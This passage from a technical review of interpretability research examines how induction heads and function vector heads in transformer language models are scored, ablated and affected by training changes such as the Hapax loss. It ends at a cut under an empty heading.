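Matching can also be a matter of degree. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed mathematically that a two-layer induction circuit can combine evidence from exact and partial matches. (An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens.) Suppose the circuit compares the last $k$ tokens with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position $s$, and $M_s$ of them agree. In the simplest version, the predicted probability of token $m$ is

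$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s = m} e^{\beta M_s}}{\sum_s e^{\beta M_s}}$$

where $x_s$ is the token at position $s$ and $\beta$ determines how sharply the circuit favours better matches. If $\beta$ is very large, only the best matches count. If it is zero, the circuit predicts each token according to how often it has appeared.

Suppose the last two tokens are "the red" and $e^\beta = 3$. "The red" appeared once before, followed by "door", and this exact match gets a weight of 9. "A red" appeared twice, both times followed by "car", and each of these partial matches gets a weight of 3. Ten other positions match neither token and get a weight of 1 each. The prediction is 36% "door" and 24% "car", with the remaining 40% spread over other tokens. Partial matches are useful when an exact match is rare and may be a coincidence.

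Attention to a start-of-text token can have a similar effect by adding the same small amount to every token's count, so the model does not treat a token as impossible just because it has never followed the current context. D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which the next token depended on the previous two, and found the attention patterns that their theory predicts. The vocabulary had only five tokens, so these experiments do not show how heads in large language models weigh partial matches.

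The formula suggests that prefix-matching scores partly reflect how sharply a head matches. In the repeated string of 50 tokens, the target shares attention with about 74 other positions on average. If the tokens are all different and the circuit compares two of them, the target receives about 84% of the attention when $\beta = 3$ and 42% when $\beta = 2$. An intermediate score could therefore come from an induction head that matches softly, rather than a head that performs induction only some of the time.

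Induction heads also differ in how they attend to text that repeats more than once. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined a cluster of induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition, head 6 to the first, and head 4 about equally to all of them. Head 7 also spread its attention to neighbouring tokens.

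When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. A preference for long prefixes could explain this, because scrambling leaves the tokens intact but breaks up the longer matches.

Another of Saanum and Schulz's results is harder to explain by a fixed preference. They scrambled the phrase into three different orders and repeated each order three times in a mixed sequence. Head 7 at first spread its attention over all the orders, but after the third phrase it attended mainly to earlier copies of the current order. Saanum and Schulz suggest that the model learns this from its prediction errors, but their evidence is attention patterns in one model, which cannot test that explanation.

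The usual test would probably miss most of these differences, as it would with the similar heads that Saanum and colleagues studied. Head 7 might score somewhat lower, though, because it attends to neighbouring tokens.

### Prefix-matching scores by mechanism

The table shows what score each kind of head receives or should receive.

| Heads | What they do | Prefix-matching score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
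| Function vector heads | Encode the task shown in the examples | Some lack the induction pattern | Measured in GPT-J |
| Concept induction heads | Copy the meaning of a whole word | Up to about 0.20 for leading heads | Measured in Llama-2-7B |
| Semantic induction heads | Encode relations between words | Could be low | Follows from the definition |
| Copy-suppressing heads | Lower the logit of a predicted token that appeared earlier | High | Follows from the mechanism |
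| Long-prefix induction heads | Copy after two or more matching tokens | Below 0.3 for one matching token, above 0.7 for more | Measured in GPT-2 Small |
| Interpolating induction heads | Combine exact and partial matches | Middling to high, depending on sharpness | Calculated from the formula |
| Context-sensitive induction heads | Ignore repetitions that do not fit the current context | High | Follows from the attention patterns |

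### Causal scores also depend on a template

To compute a causal score, researchers must choose the tasks, the prompt format and the intervention position, and each choice can leave some heads undetected.

Todd and colleagues examined only attention heads, and only their outputs at the last token, so they could have missed important heads that process the examples earlier in the prompt. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) intervenes at more than one position and finds such heads. Suppose each example follows a pattern like "lamp oak lamp", in which the third item repeats the first. At the last item of each example, symbol abstraction heads represent the items by their roles in the pattern. At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads supply the token that has that role. *The Dual-Route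 Model of Induction* equates the symbolic induction heads with function vector heads. An experiment limited to the last token would have found those but missed the symbol abstraction heads.

Function vectors also depend on the format of the prompt. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, from four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal.

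The researchers also searched for heads that represent the relation the same way regardless of format. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts and ranked heads by how well the similarity of the outputs indicated whether the two prompts shared a relation. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads are different from the concept induction heads that copy words. In every model, the top five heads on this measure had no overlap with the five that had the largest causal effects, and the two top-20 lists shared at most four heads.

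Concept vectors also affect answers more consistently than function vectors when the format of the examples used to make them changes. Opiełka and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". An antonym function vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples mostly made French word pieces more likely, and one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from.

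Concept vectors have almost no effect in prompts without examples, and inserting their heads' outputs into prompts with shuffled answers does not restore the task. The causal score therefore does not select these heads, even though they can strengthen a task already in the prompt.

Opiełka and colleagues also moved outputs between formats, for example from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts, and found the same function vector heads as before. The format thus affects what these heads output more than it affects which heads the method finds.

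*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the procedure of Todd and colleagues from worked examples to other kinds of prompt. According to Opiełka and colleagues, it found that different prompting methods produce different causal representations of the same task. A causal score from few-shot prompts may therefore not describe how a model carries out the same task from an instruction.

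Both kinds of score also treat the head as the natural unit, which may be wrong. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a simplified replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Its features could draw on the attention patterns of several heads. When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that some mechanisms are spread over several heads, and no single head would have to score highly. The researchers present the result as preliminary.

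### Inspecting heads on ordinary text

Another approach is to see what a head does on a large sample of text before choosing a task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this and used on its model Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool shows the texts on which a head is most active and where it attends in them. It also estimates which features at the positions the head attends from and to caused the attention, and which features the head copied.

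Some heads in Haiku 3.5 perform what the researchers call fuzzy induction. One matches rhymes in poetry. At "gleam", which had not appeared before, it attends to the line break after "dream" and promotes another line break. Its output works like that of a literal induction head, but it matches sounds instead of tokens. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or items in the same position in two lists.

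Luger and colleagues also calculated an induction score on ordinary text, using only exact token repetitions. The score detected literal copying heads, mostly in early layers, but did not track the fuzzy matching that is more common in the middle layers.

A head's activity on ordinary text can also show that its name is too narrow. Earlier work at Anthropic identified a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts where it was most active contained such a question. The head seems to identify which earlier content the model is about to mention, and choosing an answer is one instance of that.

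Some attention heads do several unrelated jobs. One in Haiku 3.5 helps measure the width of a line, and also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and found only 14 that seemed to have a single role. A head with a high prefix-matching score may therefore be important partly for reasons other than induction.

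HeadVis has its own limitations. Researchers choose which heads and examples to examine, and the token a head attends to can be misleading when earlier heads have written other information at that position. In one text about a trip to Zambia, for example, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia.

The head that connects the two parts of a year does so strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. The researchers discovered this limit only by trying different years in the same sentence. The head's attention patterns and the estimates of what caused them had not revealed it, and they also don't measure how much the model's answers depend on a head.

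## Removing high-scoring heads: effects on tasks beyond copying

Removing high-scoring heads usually makes a model worse at copying. Studies up to 2024 mostly supported the broader claim that induction heads also drive few-shot learning. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt reported that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task shown in the prompt. They also found that in models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads that are not also function vector heads lowers accuracy little more than removing random heads. Later experiments suggest that whether induction heads drive few-shot learning depends on the task and on how the model was built.

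### Early support from large models

Bansal and colleagues estimated how much each head in OPT-66B mattered for 14 language tasks, including question answering and commonsense reasoning. Testing all 4,608 heads by removing them one at a time would have taken too long, so they used gradients. If $A_h$ is a head's output and $L$ is the loss on the correct answer, the head's importance is the average over examples of

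$$\left| A_h \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_h} \right|$$

This approximates how much the loss would change if the head's output were set to zero. Because of the absolute value, a head also counts as important if removing it would lower the loss.

Bansal and colleagues then removed heads in order, starting with the least important. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. The total prefix-matching score of the remaining heads fell slowly until 40% were gone, then steeply, so the least important heads did little prefix matching. Heads that mattered when the prompt contained examples tended to have higher prefix-matching scores than heads that mattered when it contained none.

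This evidence is correlational because the researchers never removed the induction heads as a group. Accuracy also held steady until well past the 40% mark, so the model could lose some of its prefix matching without getting worse at the tasks.

Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 1% and top 3% of heads by prefix-matching score in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. The top 1% is about 10 heads in Llama and 23 in InternLM2. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

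Their main tasks use invented labels. In one, the label is "Foo" if a string of letters repeats, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it does not. In another, "Foo" means a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" means a piece of furniture followed by a profession. If the query is "mango shark", the examples never include a pair like "mango monkey", so the model can't find the label by matching one word. The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing gives about 50% with two labels and 25% with four.

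| Model and task | Examples | Intact | Without top 1% | Without random 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 10 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 20 | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 10 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
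| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 10 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 20 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing high-scoring heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in every row. Because the random heads were matched by layer, this is good evidence that the high-scoring heads matter for these tasks.

Crosbie and Shutova also found the effect on ordinary classification tasks, where they measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the highest-scoring 1% of heads eliminated 63.8% of this improvement, compared with 11.8% for random heads. In sentiment classification, removing the high-scoring heads caused a loss of 113%, more than the entire improvement. Hate-speech detection was an exception, with no clear difference between removing these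 heads and removing random ones.

### What the heads were doing in these tasks

In the letter tasks, removing an induction head could lower accuracy even if the head had no role in learning from the examples. In the query "X H X H", an induction head at the second "X" attends to the first "H", which may help the model notice the repetition inside the query.

A second experiment by Crosbie and Shutova counts against this explanation. They left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. For the letter tasks, they blocked only attention to labels, line breaks and colons, so the heads could still compare letters. Blocking the top 1% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy on repeated letters by 26.0 points, compared with 31.6 points when the heads were removed entirely. Most of the damage therefore came from losing access to the examples.

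However, blocking attention cannot distinguish induction heads from function vector heads, because both attend to the example answers, which are the labels in these tasks. The experiment shows that the heads depend on information from the labels, but not whether they use it to copy a label or to represent the task.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on similar pattern tasks. When an input contained the pattern, removing one high-scoring head had little effect, but removing more than three effectively stopped the model from detecting it. The paper also reports that removing induction heads easily breaks the model, so some of this loss may not be specific to pattern recognition.

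### Separating induction heads from function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to find function vector heads and a separate set of 19 to measure few-shot accuracy.

In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score shared no heads. In the other five, the two groups shared 5–15% of their heads. Randomly chosen groups of this size would share about 2%.

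The two scores are more closely related than they appear from these figures. In most models, the function vector heads had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, that means ranks of roughly 50 to 100. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score could therefore also remove many of the best function vector heads.

To separate the effects of induction heads from those of function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt introduced ablation with exclusion. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors and removed the next-ranked induction head instead. When removing function vector heads, they similarly skipped the top 2% of induction heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads.

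Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. When the strongest function vector heads were spared, however, the effect was close to that of removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially when the strongest induction heads were spared. The gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model the effects were similar.

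The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking in models with at least 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads affected it more than removing function vector heads. This gap narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either type of head did not have much more effect than removing random heads.

### Do the three explanations resolve the conflict?

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work reached a different conclusion: it measured in-context learning differently, it did not account for heads with both roles, and it sometimes studied only small models. They consider the choice of measurement the most important.

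Differences in measurement and model size largely explain why Yin and Steinhardt's results differ from those of Olsson and colleagues, who measured token loss and ran their ablations only in small models. But these factors don't explain the results of Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy and whose two models are both larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

The remaining explanation, that some induction heads also carry function vectors, is less complete than it first seems. In seven of Yin and Steinhardt's models, no head was in the top 2% on both induction and function vector scores, so removing the top 1% of induction heads removes the same heads whether or not the top function vector heads are excluded. Crosbie and Shutova saw large effects after removing only 1% of heads, so overlap can explain their results only if a few of those heads also carried function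 vectors. This is possible, since a few heads can matter a lot, but they didn't measure function vector scores.

The results may differ partly because the tasks do. In Crosbie and Shutova's tests, the correct label is already in the prompt, so a head can help by copying it. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translating a word or naming the country a park is in, require an answer that usually isn't in the examples. Induction heads could therefore matter for choosing among labels in the prompt but contribute little to an average over 19 tasks that mostly require something else. Testing this would require running both sets of tasks on the same model with the same heads removed.

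### Testing the exclusion method

Excluding heads that also score highly for function vectors could leave the most important induction heads out of the test. Some of the excluded heads may support few-shot learning precisely because they perform induction. In a model with 1,024 heads, an overlap of 5–15% is one to three of the top 20. Leaving two or three intact could still make a large difference, since removing just two induction heads nearly eliminated copying in OLMo 1B.

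The method is also partly circular. Setting aside the heads with the largest causal effects on few-shot answers makes it more likely that the remaining heads will have small effects. It isn't fully circular, because a head that only copies would probably have a low function vector score, so the method would not set it aside. But Yin and Steinhardt chose one group of heads for its causal effect on few-shot answers and the other for its attention to random tokens, then compared them on few-shot answers. This comparison favors the first group, even when selection and testing use separate tasks.

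*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate function vector heads in three Pythia models by how sensitive they were to the labels in the examples, and distinguished heads that write the task information from heads that cancel it. Removing the cancelling heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in every setting. These heads would probably have low or negative function vector scores, so excluding heads with high function vector scores from the ablation would not spare them. If some also have high induction scores, removing them could raise accuracy and hide damage from removing other induction heads.

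These objections make it hard to conclude that induction plays no part in few-shot learning in large models. They weaken the finding about function vector heads less, since removing those heads reduced accuracy even when the strongest induction heads were left in place. A more direct test of the disputed heads would remove only those that score highly on both measures, then compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing heads that score equally highly on just one measure, testing each type separately.

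### From induction heads to function vector heads

The overlap between the two kinds of head may come from how they develop. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to improve around the time induction heads appeared and kept improving gradually.

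Many of the final function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, but those scores then fell as the heads' function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both induction and something else, and their induction scores may fall because their attention has to serve both purposes. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because removing function vector heads without high induction scores also harms few-shot accuracy. However, that result covers only heads with one role, so it does not show what the heads with mixed roles are doing.

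The first explanation is also incomplete, because some function vector heads have low induction scores throughout training. And a head's history cannot show that its early induction behaviour was necessary, since models might form function vector heads just as well without it.

### The same training data, different weight on induction

Comparing Pythia with GPT-2 or Llama changes the data, architecture and training all at once. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, published in October 2026, offers a more controlled comparison. It trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order:

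- A standard model with 36 separate layers and about 3 billion parameters.
- A grown model that started with 4 layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle layers until it had 36. The copies then trained separately.
- A looped model that had 28 separate layers but applied eight of them twice, so text also passed through 36 layers.

The researchers used Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion rule when removing heads. When they removed a large enough share of the induction heads, few-shot performance and the token-loss difference both fell more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. Function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three.

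With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing function vector heads soon levelled off over the course of a text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. Induction heads eventually became more important than function vector heads for predicting the next token in the grown and looped models, but not in the standard model.

Layer copying may explain the grown model's result. Of its 12 strongest induction heads, 10 came from two heads in the original four-layer model. These duplicates may have given the model more induction heads to rely on, which could also explain why the difference appeared only with larger removals.

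The few-shot tests may have understated the importance of induction heads because the researchers replaced a head's output only at the last token of the prompt and at the tokens generated after it. The heads could still work normally while the model read the examples. In the token-loss tests, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs at every position, so the two results differ in where the heads were missing as well as in what was measured. This affects the comparison between measurements more than the comparison between models, since all three models were treated the same way.

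The study trained only one model of each kind at each size, so it cannot show how much the results depend on random initialization.

### Four tasks in three models

Xu tested whether the same kinds of head matter for the same tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. One of the four tasks was the name task described earlier, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". The others were:

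- **Later year:** complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits that make the second year later than the first.
- **Next in a series:** continue a series of five days, months, ordinals or numbers.
- **Matching a name to a city:** complete "Anna lives in Rome. Tom lives in Paris. Anna lives in".

Removing the induction heads changed accuracy on the name task by only 1 point in Pythia, 3 in OLMo and 1 in OLMoE. This is partly because the final "to" in the prompt also appears in "went to the park", so a head that matches only that token would wrongly predict "the".

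Induction is more useful for matching names to cities. A head that matches only "in" finds both Rome and Paris, but one that matches "Anna lives in" finds only Rome. Removing the induction heads lowered accuracy by 13.8 points in Pythia and 17.6 in OLMo. Removing random heads lowered it by 7.6 points in Pythia and raised it by 6.0 in OLMo. In OLMoE, removing either group lowered accuracy by about 6 points. The random heads are only a rough guide because Xu matched them to another group chosen for the task, not to the induction heads. Even so, the same induction heads appear to matter much more for one task than for another within a single model.

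For each case, the table shows the group of heads that Xu identifies as most important and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing that group.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | Previous-token heads (−82) | Heads attending to the repeated name (−32) | Heads attending to the correct name (−18) |
| Later year | Heads attending to the starting year (−69) | Heads attending to the starting year (−1) | Previous-token heads (−6) |
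| Next in a series | Heads selected for attention to the current item (−38) | Heads selected for attention to the current item (−81) | Previous-token heads (−58) |
| Matching a name to a city | Five heads, including three induction heads (−16) | Previous-token heads (−32) | Previous-token heads (−38) |

In the last row, previous-token heads matter most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and their effects differ by only 6 points. Xu therefore overstates how much the models differ by concluding that no two of the 12 cases have the same main mechanism with an effect of similar size. On the name task, though, each of the three models relies most on a different kind of head.

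Some entries are also weaker evidence than their size suggests. The −81 for OLMo comes from removing five heads in the first layer, but removing five random heads from that layer lowered accuracy by an average of 58 points. Accuracy can also fail to show an effect. Removing OLMo's heads for the later-year task hardly changed its accuracy, but reduced its average preference for later years over earlier ones by 2.0 logits.

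The heads chosen for a task can even interfere with it. In Pythia, Xu first selected five heads that attended to the correct city, and removing them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of them attended mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the city. After Xu excluded heads of this kind, the new group of five included three induction heads, and removing these five lowered accuracy to 32.8%. The same filter failed in OLMo, where some heads that attended mostly to the first token helped with the task.

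Each model comes from a single training run, so Xu cannot tell which of these differences come from architecture or data and which come from chance.

### Speech models

Two 2026 studies found that high-scoring heads also matter when a language model works with speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* used SpiritLM, a Llama-2-7B model trained further on speech and text. The model was given one or more examples of written sentences paired with recordings, then had to read a new sentence aloud. Zeroing the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech removed its ability to learn the task from these examples, while zeroing 50 random heads did much less damage. The example sentences in the basic test shared no words with the target sentence, so repeating them would not have helped.

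However, the study did not exclude function vector heads from removal. Fifty heads is about 5% of the model's heads, enough to include some that act as both induction and function vector heads. The random heads used for comparison also came from across the model rather than from the same layers as the high-scoring heads.

Fedorchenko and Alumäe studied speech recognition, in which a converter turns speech into input vectors and a language model transcribes it. They blocked attention to the speech in the ten highest-scoring heads of three language models. They tested each model with speech converters trained from three random starts. The table shows the percentage of words transcribed wrongly.

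| Language model | Intact | Ten high-scoring heads blocked | Ten random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6 | 7.1–8.3 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0 | 23.2–53.5 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4 | 3.9–5.5 | 3.1–3.4 |

The random heads came from the same layers, so the comparison is good evidence that the high-scoring heads help with transcription. But transcription is close to copying, because the speech vectors act as an approximate version of the words the model has to write. The result is therefore better evidence that the heads help copy from a new kind of input than that they help the model learn new tasks.

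The damage varied greatly between models, partly because ten heads are a larger share of Gemma's heads than of the other models'. The damage from blocking a head also may not reflect what that head itself contributes. In Llama, blocking one head from a pair with opposing outputs raised the error rate to 45–56%, but blocking both raised it to only 3.8–7.2%. Most of the harm from blocking one head therefore came from leaving the other unopposed.

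### Universality beyond copying

These experiments do not challenge the weakest universality claim, which concerns only whether the heads are present.

There is good evidence that induction heads do the same job across models when the answer is already in the prompt and an earlier match points to it, as with labels or a repeated name and city. There is much less evidence that they do so in few-shot learning generally. They hardly mattered on the name task in any of Xu's three models, and causal tests give stronger support for function vector heads than for induction heads on tasks that require knowledge from training.

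These results are inconsistent with the strongest claim about induction heads, that they matter equally in every model. Their measured importance changes with model size, and it changed when researchers built the layers differently but kept the training data the same. Some of this variation may be due to chance in a single training run, but that would still mean that two models of the same design can rely on induction heads to different degrees.

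## Experiments that change training

Ablating heads in a finished model shows which heads the model uses, but not which ones it needed during training. An induction head might help other mechanisms form early in training and then lose its own role. Removing it at the end would do little harm, as with the three heads in Pythia 1B that became attention sinks. Conversely, a finished model may depend heavily on a head, but it might have learned to do the same job another way if that head had never formed.

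This gap matters for few-shot learning because Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads. If induction is a necessary step towards function vectors, a model that never learns induction should do poorly on few-shot tasks. To test this, researchers have to change how the model is trained.

### Making induction easier

Olsson and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. They changed the attention calculation so that a head could perform induction without a previous-token head in an earlier layer, by mixing each position's key with the key of the position before it:

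$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, which the function $\sigma$ converts to a value between 0 and 1. This value sets how much of a token's key comes from that token rather than the one before it. Olsson and colleagues call the resulting mix a smeared key. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is small, the key at "Lopez" comes mostly from "Maria". A later "Maria" then matches that key, and the head picks up "Lopez" within a single layer.

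Ordinary one-layer models never show the sudden improvement in token-loss difference seen in deeper models. With smeared keys, one-layer models did show it, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the improvement cannot happen until the model can combine information about neighbouring tokens, as induction requires.

The experiment provides less evidence about few-shot learning, because it measured only token loss. Smeared keys also let every head use the previous token for any purpose, not only induction. Since the change made induction easier, the experiment could not show what a model learns without induction.

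### Removing the incentive to copy

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes the opposite experiment, in which the researchers first tried to suppress induction heads directly. In a model with 160 million parameters, they reset any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. The model kept developing ways to copy as long as copying helped predict the text, and it ended up with about three times as many induction heads as an ordinary model. When the researchers also reset the optimizer's stored information about those heads, training stalled.

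They therefore changed what the model is rewarded for. Their method, Hapax, takes its name from *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the training loss if the same token has already followed the same previous token in the current context. The set of excluded positions is

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \ \text{for some } i < j \,\}$$

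In "Maria Lopez sealed the letter before Maria Lopez left", the second "Lopez" does not count towards the loss, but the second "Maria" does because nothing before it would let an induction head predict it. The model still receives the whole text as input, including the repetitions.

Hapax penalizes incorrect copying without rewarding correct copying, so a model may learn to avoid repetition rather than merely fail to learn copying. For example, if the text had continued with "Maria Garcia", "Garcia" would count toward the loss, and a head that promoted "Lopez" there would increase it.

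The researchers trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with 1 billion parameters, using Pythia's settings and the same random seed. They trained each for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. For the Hapax model, they left 13.2 billion of these tokens (31.7%) out of the loss.

At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random strings was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. To check whether training on fewer tokens caused the drop, the researchers trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens chosen at random. It reached 93.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax at the same step, so the choice of tokens caused the drop. Hapax also seems to have regained some copying ability later in training. If the ordinary model was still above 90% at the end, a 66% reduction leaves Hapax at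 about 30%.

### Few-shot accuracy without much copying

The researchers then gave both models five worked examples of each of 34 tasks they call abstractive, meaning that the model has to produce the answer rather than copy it. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for Hapax. The difference was statistically significant on 22 tasks, and Hapax did better on 13 of those.

Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers repeated the test using only examples whose answers differed from the query's. The ordinary model's average fell to 15.1%, and Hapax's rose to 22.1%. Hapax now did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a significant difference. The table shows percent accuracy on some of the tasks.

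| Task | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer withheld | Hapax, answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Singular to plural | 63.9 | 76.6 | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Capitalize a whole word | 78.2 | 59.0 | 78.2 | 59.0 |
| Person to instrument | 23.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |
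| News topic (AG News) | 32.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Commonsense questions | 20.4 | 5.2 | 11.2 | 10.0 |

The first three rows are the most informative because their tasks have many possible answers, so withholding the correct answer changes little. Hapax does better either way. Both models were also more accurate on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were learning from the examples and not only recalling facts from training.

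Hapax did much worse than the ordinary model on sentiment and AG News, but the ordinary model's lead doesn't show much skill at classification. Much of it seems to come from recognizing that the answer must be one of the labels in the prompt. Picking one of those labels at random would score about 50% on sentiment, which has two, and about 25% on AG News, which has four. Hapax scored only 17.4% on sentiment, which suggests that it often gave neither label. On the commonsense questions, which have five options, the ordinary model did no better than guessing.

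Recognizing the set of labels is a kind of in-context learning, and reusing a label means copying it. These losses therefore fit Crosbie and Shutova's finding that removing induction heads hurts performance on tasks with invented labels.

The scores with the answer withheld need the same caution, because they may favour Hapax unfairly. On the sentiment task, withholding the correct label means that all five examples have the wrong one. A model that tends to repeat will almost always fail, so one that has learned to avoid repetition has an advantage even if it learns nothing from the examples. This makes the result on 26 of 28 tasks weaker evidence than it looks. The 13 wins on the original test have a different weakness, because both models scored below 10% on five of them, including antonyms (2.2% against 0.7%).

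Two more pairs of 1-billion-parameter models, trained from other random starts on different hardware, showed the same general pattern, as did one pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models. In the larger pair, Hapax did better on 19 of 27 tasks in the original test but was still behind on sentiment, AG News and commonsense questions.

### The induction heads that remain

Hapax weakened induction heads without eliminating them. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, most of them in a sudden jump. In the Hapax model, only one did, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 steps.

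Many of the other high-scoring heads no longer act as induction heads. The researchers took the ten highest-scoring heads one at a time and replaced each head's output at the last token with its average. In the Hapax model, six of the ten had been lowering the probability of the repeated token, compared with two in the ordinary model. A survey that looked for one head with a high prefix-matching score would count both models as having induction heads, even though one repeats text far better than the other.

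The Hapax model also seems to depend less on its previous-token heads. Removing the two strongest brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but did less damage in the Hapax model. Function vector heads formed in the Hapax model too, and removing them harmed performance on abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did. Concept induction heads formed to a similar extent in both models.

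A stricter version of Hapax reduces copying further by also leaving near-repetitions out of the loss, such as "National" with and without a leading space. It treats two tokens as matching if the cosine similarity of their input vectors is above 0.3. This threshold is so low that it also excludes many tokens that copying would not predict. The stricter version removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss, and its accuracy on repeated random strings was 89% below the ordinary model's.

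Few-shot accuracy also fell, to an average of 10.9%. Of the 24 tasks where the stricter model and the ordinary one differed significantly, the stricter model did better on only 7. With the answers withheld, it averaged 12.8%, against 15.1%. This drop could come from losing more of the copying mechanism or from learning from less than half the tokens. The random-exclusion control does not distinguish between these explanations, because it matched the milder version of Hapax.

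However, the stricter model named capitals about as well as the ordinary one (29.1% against 29.6%) and translated better on average (7.9% against 4.3%). These results are the best evidence that a model can learn some abstractive tasks with very little copying, though they do not show that it can learn them without any.

Some prefix matching survives even when training never rewards it. To investigate why, the researchers took a randomly initialized model and inserted the output of a layer containing a strong previous-token head, taken from the ordinary model at step 5,000. The highest prefix-matching score among later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although those heads were untrained. Models need information about the previous token for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word, and random differences between heads seem to make some of them respond to it by prefix matching. It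 may therefore be difficult to train a language model with no prefix matching.

### Adding text that rewards copying

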